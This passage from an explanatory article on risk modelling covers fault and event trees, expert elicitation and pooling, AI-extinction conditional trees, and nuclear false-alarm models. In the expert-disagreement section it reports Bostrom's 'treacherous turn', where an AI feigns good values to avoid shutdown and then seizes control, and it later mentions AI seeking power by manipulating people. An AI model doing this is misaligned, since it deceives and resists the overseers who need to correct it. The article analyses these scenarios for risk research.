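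Analysts can also merge stages. Five of the 17 stages described how the terrorists would produce and process the agent, and their answers could be combined in 108 ways. Replacing them with one yes-or-no question would reduce the theoretical number of paths from about a billion to about 19 million. But the model would lose the separate steps, which may correspond to things that intelligence agencies can look for, such as equipment for drying spores.

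### The order of the questions

The National Academies note that analysts can arrange the forks of an event tree in whichever order best fits their information, even if events happen in a different order. If the probabilities are consistent, the answer is the same, because P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B). But experts may find one of these conditional probabilities much harder to judge than the other.

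In the technology example, early arrival has a probability of 0.2 and the safeguards then fail with probability 0.8, so the probability of both is 0.16. An analyst could instead ask whether the technology arrives at all (0.4), whether the safeguards fail if it does (0.5), and whether it arrived early if they failed. The correct answer to the last question is 0.8, and the product is again 0.16. But an expert might reason that early and late arrival are equally likely and answer 0.5. The total risk would still be 0.20, but early arrival would seem to cause half of it instead of four fifths. A government might then see less reason to delay the technology.

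The order of events can also make a tree awkward to use. The bioterrorism assessment put the choice of agent third, after the frequency of attack and the target, although its purpose was to rank agents. The tree was so large that the analysts split it into 28 trees, one for each agent, and combined the results. They did not consider attacks that used several agents at once.

When forks represent decisions, the analyst cannot freely rearrange them, because their order determines what each side knows. A tree in which the government protects the stadium before the terrorists choose a target describes a different situation from one in which the terrorists choose first.

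### Technologies that nobody included

Of the 28 agents in the bioterrorism assessment, 27 were natural pathogens and one was an engineered strain of anthrax that resists several drugs. The assessment effectively gave any other engineered agent a probability of zero. The probabilities at a fork must add up to 1, so leaving out a branch also makes the others look too likely. If there was a 20% chance that terrorists would use something not on the list, the assessment overstated the probability of the listed agents by a quarter on average.

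A branch for "any other agent" would correct the sum, but the analyst would have to estimate how many people an unknown agent would kill and which defences would work against it. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Carlsmith writes that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered, and that he tried to allow for this in his probabilities.

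The missing technology might also be a safeguard. The committee imagined a detector for biological agents as small and cheap as a smoke alarm. Together with rapid quarantine, it would cut the expected deaths from every agent by two thirds. This would not have changed any of the assessment's published results, including the ranking of agents, because the analysts had scaled the agents' average risks to add up to 1.

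## How do published arguments and expert judgement become structure and numbers?

Someone has to decide which events belong in the tree before anyone can give them probabilities, and people who are good at one task may be bad at the other. Barrett and Baum suggest dividing the work. Experts on artificial superintelligence (ASI) would decide the structure, such as which major technical steps ASI requires. Experts on technology forecasting would supply the numbers, such as how long steps of that kind usually take. They suggest this because AI experts' forecasts of progress have often been badly wrong, while forecasters may not know which steps matter.

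### How a disagreement becomes part of a tree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) build published claims into ASI-PATH, the fault tree for ASI. They use a disagreement between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in two articles. They first identify three questions on which the two men disagree.

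**Could humans tell that an AI has bad values?** Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it knows humans would otherwise reprogram it or shut it down, then seizes control once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks an AI of less than human intelligence could not keep up such a complicated lie and would do something visibly bad before it learned to hide its values. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

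**How hard is it to give an AI good values?** Bostrom argues that it is easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human values. Goertzel discusses a reply by Kaj Sotala, who accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but points out that AIs are getting better at learning complex things.

**Would an AI acquire good values by itself?** Bostrom expects an AI to protect its current goals so that its future self will pursue them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice.

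Next, Baum and colleagues ask which node each answer would affect. The last two questions match conditions already in ASI-PATH, "human attempts to make its goals safe fail" and "the AI does not make its own goals safe". The first question has no node of its own. Baum and colleagues place it under "containment fails", because they reason that if humans can recognise bad values early, they can contain the AI while it is still too weak to resist. Containment also depends on factors such as the speed of the takeoff, so they let the disagreement change this node's probability by only ten percentage points.

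The claim about converging values should lower the probability of one condition in the tree and raise that of another. Goertzel admits that universal values might be abstract enough to include value systems that humans would find abhorrent, so an ASI that started with good values could drift away from them. In the tree, this drift would count as a failure of the human attempt to make the ASI's goals safe. Baum and colleagues mention the drift, but in their numbers the claim only lowers the risk.

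### Weighting two experts

Baum and colleagues then choose a probability to represent each man's position on each condition, and a weight for how likely they think he is to be right.

| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
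| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

For example, the weighted probability for containment is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. Multiplying the three weighted probabilities gives a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Baum and colleagues chose the numbers with little effort, to illustrate the method. The result is not a serious estimate of the risk, and they do not present it as one. They set the probability of each of the tree's other three conditions to 1, although they think humans may well never create a seed AI. They also assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right on each question, when both could be wrong.

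The model is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. It gives Bostrom's treacherous turn a weight of 0.1, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to deceive people with a web of lies. Somebody looking at today's AIs might prefer 0.9, but that change would raise the probability of catastrophe only from 25% to 29%, because the question has so little effect on containment. A weight of 0.9 on Bostrom's view of how hard it is to give an AI good values would raise the probability to 39%.

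Weighting each question separately also assumes that being right about one question is no evidence of being right about another. With equal weights on every question, this method gives 26%. If the observer instead thinks one of the two men is right about everything but can't tell which, the probability is halfway between 51% and 10%, or about 31%. The best estimate is probably between 26% and 31%, since being right about one question is some evidence of being right about the others, as Soares argued about Carlsmith's steps.

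Baum and colleagues also use the model to examine how strictly to confine an AI. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also stop the AI from learning human values, which makes human attempts to give it safe goals more likely to fail. Bostrom has favoured isolating the whole project, while Goertzel wants the AI to interact with many people. If strict confinement cut the probability that containment fails from 0.51 to 0.41 but raised the probability that human attempts fail from 0.55 to 0.75, the product would rise from 0.28 to 0.31, increasing the risk. If it halved the probability that containment fails, it would reduce the risk even if human attempts were certain to fail.

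### Asking experts for probabilities

Baum and colleagues inferred numbers from what two experts had written. Analysts can also ask experts directly, through a structured procedure called expert elicitation.

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that all the experts answer the same question. The experts then practise estimating their own uncertainty. According to Beard and colleagues, a few hours of practice with free tools is enough for most people to do this reliably, so that they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Few of the researchers who have published estimates of existential risk report having had such training.

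The experts then make private estimates, so that the most senior person in the room doesn't influence the others. Next they compare reasons, since one may know something the others have missed. Finally, they revise their estimates in private, and the analyst combines them.

Experts may reject the question. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished elicitation in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most of them then gave fairly consistent answers. One still considered it impossible, but only because public health measures would always stop the disease in time. An analyst could add the failure of those measures to a tree, so asking experts for numbers can also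 improve the structure.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a newer variant that does not aim for consensus. The risk analyst Roger Cooke weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Cooke (2007) says the goal of structured expert judgement is to treat experts' judgements as scientific data.

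| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange reasons | A facilitator circulates anonymous summaries | They discuss them directly | They answer individually |
| Aim of the exchange | Usually agreement | A shared understanding of the question and the evidence | None |
| Final number | Combines the last round of estimates | Combines anonymous second estimates | Gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions |
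| Main weakness | Experts may give in to the majority | Discussion may push people towards extremes | The test questions may not resemble the real one |

There is some evidence that discussion helps. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. It also reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that the method has accurately predicted which research findings will replicate. However, replications usually give an answer within a few years, much sooner than most questions about catastrophes can be answered.

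In Cooke's method, experts give a low, a middle and a high value for each test quantity. They should be 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and high values. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect two true values to fall outside these ranges. Suppose four fall outside Anna's ranges and twelve fall outside Ben's, half below and half above, and the rest are split evenly around the middle values. Cooke's score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.6 for Anna and about one in a million for Ben. The method also rewards narrow ranges, but these could not make up for Ben's much lower score, so Anna would get practically all the weight.

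Beard and colleagues write that multiple studies have found this weighting more accurate than a simple average. This comparison is fair only if the researchers test the weights on questions they did not use to set them. If 20 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one gets eight or more right by luck, and giving that person extra weight would not improve predictions of the next ten tosses.

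Forecasts of future events avoid this problem, because forecasters are weighted by their past accuracy before anyone knows the next answers. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited over 2,000 people to forecast world events, got its most accurate predictions by giving more weight to those with the best records. This is good evidence that weighting can help on questions that weren't used to set the weights. However, the best forecasters did much worse on events more than 12 months ahead. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to test whether someone good at predicting next year's AI is also good at predicting a catastrophe decades away.

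Other ways of setting weights have problems too. Experts can rate one another, but Beard and colleagues doubt that such ratings mean much for existential risk. Analysts can also ask the same question twice and give more weight to experts whose answers stay the same. In one study of sea-level rise, experts answered again after two years without access to their first answers. But an expert whose answer changes may have learned something in the meantime.

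### Pooling estimates with beta distributions

An expert who says 20% after studying forty cases knows more than one who says 20% after studying five, and a good method of combining estimates should take account of this. Barrett and Baum describe one that uses beta distributions. A beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of an unknown probability is. The analyst treats an expert's knowledge as if it came from seeing n trials with y successes, where a "success" only means that the event happened. The expert's estimate is y/n, and the larger n is, the narrower the curve. Its height at probability p is proportional to

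p^(y − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − y − 1).

To pool the experts, the analyst adds up their imaginary trials:

y′ = y₁ + y₂ + …

n′ = n₁ + n₂ + …

In the fault tree example, the probability of an accident, given that the technology exists, was 0.2. Suppose this number came from two experts. The first says 50% but is very unsure, as if accidents had happened with two out of four similar technologies. The second says about 17%, as if they had happened with six out of 36. The pooled estimate is (2 + 6)/(4 + 36) = 8/40, or 20%. A simple average of the two probabilities would give 33%. The pooled curve gives a 90% chance that the probability is between about 11% and 31%.

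Few experts think in terms of imaginary trials, but an analyst can find n by asking them how much one new case would change their estimates. If the next similar technology caused an accident, the first expert's estimate should rise from 2/4 to 3/5 (50% to 60%), and the second's only from 6/36 to 7/37 (17% to 19%).

If one expert is more credible, the analyst multiplies each expert's y and n by a weight w before adding:

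y′ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

n′ = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

Giving the second expert half weight makes the pooled estimate (2 + 3)/(4 + 18), or about 23%.

#### Experts who copy one another

Adding trials is correct only if the experts have seen different evidence. Suppose nine colleagues have copied the second expert's answer. The total is then 62 accidents in 364 trials, which gives 17% and a 90% range of only about 14% to 20%. The result looks much more certain, although the copied answers add no evidence. An analyst who knows about the copying can correct for it by giving the second expert and the nine colleagues a weight of one tenth each, which restores the original 8/40.

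Experts rarely copy a number outright, but if ten of them formed their views by reading the same book, their estimates are not fully independent. Analysts can ask experts which evidence they relied on, then reduce the weights of those whose sources overlap. Discussion in a Delphi or IDEA exercise deliberately creates the same kind of overlap. By the second round, each expert has taken in some of the others' evidence, so adding up all their trials would count that evidence several times. Making the weights add up to 1 is safer, because the pooled answer is then no more certain than a typical expert's.

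### When to leave experts unpooled

Barrett and Baum, citing Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), argue that experts' judgements should sometimes be left separate. If the experts disagree because their fundamental assumptions differ, pooling hides the disagreement that a decision-maker most needs to know about. Barrett and Baum would pool judgements only from experts whose assumptions are roughly similar. Otherwise, they recommend finding the inputs that affect the result most and showing how the result depends on them.

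*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a case in which pooling would be misleading. The project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of these numbers is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. The choice of formula changes the answer more than sixfold, and neither answer matches either group's view.

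Pooling estimates node by node can also produce a combination that few of the experts accept. Suppose one expert gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another says 50% and 50%, and a third says 10% and 90%. The medians are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. But the experts' overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues point out that surveys about superintelligence can have the same problem. An analyst can avoid it by running the whole tree separately for each expert and then combining the results.

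A government can often choose a policy without pooling experts' probabilities, although the main argument for pooling is that it has to choose one policy and a single probability is easier to act on than twenty. If a safeguard is worth its cost on both the sceptics' and the concerned experts' numbers, the government doesn't need to decide which group is right.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) divided the work much as Barrett and Baum did. They started with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as AI reducing the world's population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it, usually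 one for each of three dates before 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.

A conditional tree records these events and how much each would change the answer. It is a simplified Bayesian network, but its connections need not represent causes. An event can belong in the tree as a warning sign, even if it would do nothing to bring about extinction.

Question writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. One was whether, by 2050, an AI would seek power, for example by acquiring resources or manipulating people, and developers would have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of over $5 million. After a quick first round to narrow the list, eight superforecasters and 11 experts took the most promising questions and estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

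The researchers scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer is expected to remove. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate to 30% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to 5% if it does not appear. The question's score is then about 14%. If the warning sign had only a 1% chance of appearing, the score would fall to about 0.5%, because the answer would almost certainly be no, which would barely change the estimate.

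| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
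| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment is very difficult and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts learned most from questions about alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Among the questions for 2030, the one about access to money and voting scored highest in both groups.

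The ranking is fragile. One superforecaster gave that event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This person's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The differences between questions were not statistically significant in either group. The superforecasters also found the project's questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, which is a stronger result. However, those websites do not choose questions for this purpose, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that their method takes a lot of work.

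The last event in the table supports Keith's case for not pooling experts' estimates. It made the experts more worried about extinction but made the superforecasters less worried on average, perhaps because they took it as a sign that there would be no powerful AI at all. A pooled estimate would make the event seem hardly to matter, even though it matters a great deal to the experts and the two groups disagree about what it would mean.

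The numbers also depend heavily on who supplies them. Before considering any of the events, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts put it at 16.8%. Seven superforecasters later gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four of the events. By then their average had risen to 0.94%, because recent news or thinking through the scenarios had made two of them more worried. If all four events happened, their average would rise to about 10%, still below the experts' initial average. The study cannot show whether forecasting skill explains the gap, because McCaslin and colleagues recruited sceptical superforecasters and concerned experts, and found many of the experts through their funders and contacts.

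They also asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to help choose the questions by predicting which ones the experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, these stand-ins' ratings tended to be the opposite of the experts' own. One question, picked at random from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters had rated poorly, came second in the experts' ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about later models that use language models as stand-in experts.

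### Experts who never learn the answer

People learn to forecast by finding out when they were wrong, but somebody who estimates the risk of extinction by 2100 may never find out. A prediction market also cannot pay anyone who correctly bets on extinction. One proposal is to trade something that would be useful after a global catastrophe, such as access to survival shelters.

Barrett and Baum recommend including intermediate events that analysts can check sooner. Near misses can also provide some feedback, as they do for nuclear war. The first conditional-tree questions will have answers by 2030, which will show how good the forecasters' probabilities for those events were and whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.

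However, we cannot use these answers to test how well an event predicts extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and says it would double the risk of extinction. If the event happens, that is evidence about the 30%. If the forecaster then doubles their estimate of the risk, that shows only that they are consistent, not that doubling it was right.

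## What have fault trees of nuclear war found?

Nuclear war is a better test of fault trees than artificial superintelligence because analysts can count some of the events at the bottom of the tree, such as false alarms. There have been many false alarms, and at least one crisis in which somebody might have believed one, but no country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm.

### A tree of false alarms

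*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack by the other and launches missiles in what it believes is a counterattack. The model excludes deliberate first strikes and launches without leaders' orders.

When one type of sensor in the American warning system, such as a satellite, shows signs of an attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, confirms the signs, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they become highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch. Below, a "minor alarm" is one that prompts a display conference, and a "serious alarm" is one that also prompts a threat conference. Barrett and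 colleagues assume that Russia's system works in much the same way.

```
A country launches because of a false alarm
└─ OR
   ├─ In a calm period
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ A serious false alarm occurs
   │     ├─ The alarm reaches the leaders
   │     └─ The leaders launch
   └─ In a crisis
      └─ AND
         ├─ A US–Russia crisis is under way
         ├─ A serious false alarm occurs, or
         │  a minor one that nobody explains in time
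         ├─ The alarm reaches the leaders
         └─ The leaders launch
```

A terrorist nuclear attack that resembles a missile strike can also serve as the alarm in both branches. Leaders might never believe an alarm during a calm period, so Barrett and colleagues ran the model with the calm branch ("Danger Calm") and without it ("Safe Calm").

### Where the numbers came from

The alarm data cover only the United States from 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year. Four of the seven years had no serious alarms, and the other three had two each. As far as is publicly known, no American alarm has reached the president's conference. Barrett and colleagues count a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 as a serious alarm that went no further, and Russia's 1995 alarm over a Norwegian scientific rocket as one that reached the leaders, who decided not to launch.

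An unexplained alarm is most dangerous when leaders have little time. If operators take y minutes on average to explain a minor alarm and leaders must decide within w minutes, the probability that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

e^(−w/y).

The model's central value for y is 3.5 minutes. In a crisis, Russian leaders would have about 16 minutes to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, so only about 1% of minor alarms would remain unexplained. If the missiles seemed to come from a submarine near the coast, the leaders would have almost no time to respond, and nearly every alarm would remain unexplained.

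The most likely rate of crises is one every 50 years, counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

There are almost no data on whether leaders would launch, so Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If an event could have happened on n occasions and never did, this gives it an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They have one such occasion for calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, which gives one third, and none for crises, which gives one half.

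### What the model found

The model drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges for its inputs. These are the resulting probabilities of an inadvertent war per year:

| | With the calm branch | Crises only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

A crisis is under way less than 0.2% of the time in the model, yet crises account for about half of the mean risk. The two countries would have about 17 minor alarms during a three-week crisis. Dividing the mean risk from crises (1% a year) by the mean probability of a crisis (2.7% a year) implies that roughly one crisis in three would lead to war, which is a strong claim given how little evidence there is about leaders. The published 1% is rounded, so the model's actual figure could be anywhere from a fifth to just over a half.

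The most influential inputs are the time available to respond to minor alarms, the number of serious alarms, the share of apparent attacks that seem to come from submarines, and the probability that leaders launch. No single input dominates in every version of the model. Removing the calm branch cuts the median risk by two thirds. The probability of nuclear terrorism is very uncertain, but it matters little because ordinary false alarms are much more common.

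Longer response times could lower the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the risk. Barrett and colleagues warn that either measure could create new dangers, for example if one country learned to detect when the other was off alert.

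### From alarms to the risk over fifty years

A simplified version of the calm branch shows how a rate of alarms becomes a probability of war. The United States had six serious alarms in seven years. If Russia had as many, there were 12/7, or about 1.7, a year between them. That makes about 63 in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, the period for which Barrett and colleagues assume these warning systems were in place. If none of the 63 reached the leaders, the average probability that the next one will is 1/65. With a one in three chance of a launch, the rate of war is

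λ = 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 a year,

or about one war every 110 years. This is close to the 1% a year that the full model attributes to calm periods.

Barrett and colleagues treat alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently at a constant average rate. The probability of at least one war in t years is then

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

With λ = 0.009, the probability of at least one war is 0.9% over one year, 24% over 30 years and 36% over 50 years. It rises more slowly than the number of years because some possible futures contain more than one war.

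Surprisingly, the number of alarms hardly affects this result. If there had always been half as many, there would also have been half as many occasions on which the system stopped one. The probability that an alarm reaches the leaders would rise to about 1/34, and the risk would fall by only about 4%. Barrett and colleagues found a similar, weaker effect in the full model. So this part of the estimate depends mostly on the length of the record and the one in three chance of a launch, and very little on the alarm data. (If better sensors halved the number of alarms from now on, the 1/65 would stay the same and the risk really would halve.)

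The 1/65 is also based on the assumption that no serious alarm has ever reached the leaders, although Barrett and colleagues say that the alarm over the Norwegian rocket did. Counting it would raise the probability to 2/65 and double the risk in this calculation.

Uncertainty about the yearly probability also changes the long-run chance of war. A constant 2% a year gives a 64% chance of war within 50 years. If the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the average is still 2%, but the chance of war within 50 years is only 43%, because war never happens in the 0% case.

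### Checking the model against history

Barrett and colleagues compared their estimate with the 37 years without an inadvertent war. If the yearly probability had been above 8%, the chance of such a record would have been less than 5%. Their estimate of 2% is consistent with the record, but so is almost any low estimate. By 2026 the record was 51 years long, which lowers the limit to about 6%.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 51 years without such a war | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
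|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.9% | 63% | 36% |
| 2% | 36% | 64% |
| 7% | 2% | 97% |

The record is therefore evidence against the top of the model's interval, but it can't rule out either a negligible risk or one that makes war more likely than not within 50 years.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the approach to all nuclear-armed states and to deliberate attacks. Their tree has 14 scenarios.

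| How the war begins | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| A state chooses to strike first | It is fighting a war, supporting others in a war, or in a crisis without a war. Each can escalate intentionally or inadvertently (6) |
| A state retaliates against the wrong country after a nuclear explosion | Somebody sets off a state's weapon without authority, a non-state group sets off its own, or a state's weapon explodes by accident at home or abroad (4) |
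| A state retaliates after a false alarm | The cause is a military exercise, a non-military event, human error or a technical fault (4) |

The rate of nuclear war is the rate of serious threats times the probability that one leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs in an attack times the probability that one leads to "retaliation". Baum and colleagues point out that high tension can raise all four numbers at once. Tension is a common cause, like hard water in the water heater example. If a crisis doubled both the rate of false beliefs and the chance that leaders acted on one, it would quadruple that part of the risk.

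Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened nuclear war, including the Second World War. They reject the simpler estimate of one in 72 a year, which is based on the one nuclear war in 72 years of nuclear weapons. In 1945 only one country had the weapons, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear, and that situation cannot recur.

They gave no total probability, because they thought one would require considerable guesswork and probably be badly wrong. The incidents give some idea of how often each scenario begins, but not how often it would end in war. The list probably includes a large share of the relevant conventional wars and of the incidents involving the United States, but few of the incidents related to nuclear terrorism.

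An earlier estimate by Martin Hellman (2008), which Baum and colleagues describe, relies heavily on guesses. Hellman counted three events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba. One of the three did start such a crisis. He then guessed that a crisis of this kind has a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use has a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two guesses, but Baum and colleagues argue that three events are too few to give exact values for the other two numbers.

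### Safeguards or luck?

The missing probabilities depend on how close past incidents came to war, and experts disagree about this. Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and co-authors (2014), who argue that many incidents came quite close, and Tertrais (2017), who argues that none has come close since 1945.

Sometimes the facts are in dispute. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, but the submarine was never close to firing.

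People can draw opposite lessons from a near miss even when the facts are clear. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes an alarm in 1960, when an early-warning system reported with "99.9% certainty" that Russia had launched missiles. Officers eventually worked out that it had detected the rising moon. The officers were a safeguard that worked, but they might have been less sceptical in the middle of a crisis. When a B-52 bomber had an accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe, according to a declassified report. The switch was one of several safeguards, and how lucky the escape was depends on how reliable the switch was.

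The record does rule out some extreme views. If each of the 59 incidents other than 1945 had a 5% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the world had only about a 5% chance of getting through all of them without one. At 1% each, that chance rises to 55%. So the incidents were probably not very dangerous on average. But even 1% per incident amounts to a risk of about 0.8% a year, and most of the danger may have come from a few incidents.

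The historical record may also make the past look safer than it was, because nobody would be here to count a war that had killed everybody. Beard and colleagues call this the "anthropic shadow" and note that most estimates of existential risk leave it out. It doesn't affect the record of most nuclear wars, though, because there would be survivors to record them.

Beard and his co-authors also describe a proposal by Gordon Woo to include near misses in the data by asking how else they could have turned out. For instance, three incidents that each had a 10% chance of ending in war would count as 0.3 wars. This uses more of the evidence than counting only actual wars, but somebody still has to estimate the 10%, and Lewis and Tertrais disagree about such estimates.

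### Old data and present forces

The American military stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, so the 2013 model uses the 1977–1983 rates for later years. Technical faults should have become rarer if governments bought better equipment, but serious errors continued after the Cold War. In 2010, for example, controllers lost contact with 50 American nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

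The old alarm data also cannot account for some dangers. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, recommends that nuclear-armed countries continuously check their warning and command systems for weaknesses to cyberattack. Carnegie Endowment (2018) warns that nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share bases and command systems. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on such targets in a war, which might make the attacked country fear for its nuclear forces.

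The rate of crises may also have changed. In 2013 Barrett and colleagues thought that one crisis in 50 years was probably too high a rate, because it was based mostly on the Cold War. But Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a realistic possibility of intense conventional war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. In the version of the 2013 model with only the crisis branch, the risk is roughly proportional to the probability of a crisis, so doubling that probability roughly doubles the estimated risk. The model would still omit China and North Korea, and any war that escalated without a false alarm.

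The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the main difficulties in applying probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear war are identifying the scenarios and estimating their probabilities and consequences. They suggested that narrower questions may be more useful to decision-makers, such as whether the command system's communications work as intended. Engineers can test communications, but not how a president would respond to a convincing false alarm. The committee's terms of reference excluded analysing leaders' launch decisions, although these are among the most influential inputs in the 2013 model and there is almost no data on them.

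## How are the two trees joined in one Bayesian network?

In the nuclear war models, a crisis can raise several probabilities at once. Early arrival might do the same in the technology example. The event tree shows that early arrival leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Early arrival may also make accidents more likely, but accidents appear only in the fault tree. To include both effects, an analyst can convert each tree into a Bayesian network and merge the parts the trees share.

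### Converting the fault tree

Portinale and Bobbio (1999), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give the following procedure:

1. Make a node for each basic event and give it that event's probability. These are root nodes, which means that no arrows point to them. If a basic event appears in several places in the tree, make only one node for it.
2. Make a node for each gate.
3. Draw an arrow to each gate from each of its inputs.
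4. Fill in each gate's conditional probability table. The output of an AND gate has a probability of 1 if all the inputs occur and 0 otherwise. The output of an OR gate has a probability of 1 if at least one input occurs and 0 otherwise.

The tables contain only 0 and 1 because the inputs to a gate completely determine its output. In the technology example, the OR gate for misuse (0.1) and accident (0.2) works like this:

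| Misuse | Accident | Probability of this combination | Gate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1 |

Adding the three combinations with an output of 1 gives 0.28, the same as the OR formula. Bobbio, Portinale and colleagues (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping Fault Trees*, showed that analysts can convert any fault tree this way and still calculate everything they could before. The conversion lets the analyst add things that a fault tree can't represent, though it doesn't improve the answer by itself.

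It is easy to get the rule about repeated events wrong. Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova (2017), in *Fault Trees and Belief Networks in Risk Modelling*, give a sample tree in which an AND gate joins two OR gates, and one basic event, with a probability of 0.03, is an input to both. They multiply the probabilities of the two OR gates and get 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, as if the gates were independent. But the repeated event triggers both gates by itself, so the correct answer is just over 0.03. Because of this mistake, they put the top event at 2% when it should be about 5%. The network they derive from the same tree has a single node for the repeated event, and calculating it gives the correct 5%. (Finding the minimal cut sets would also have revealed the problem.)

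### Converting the event tree

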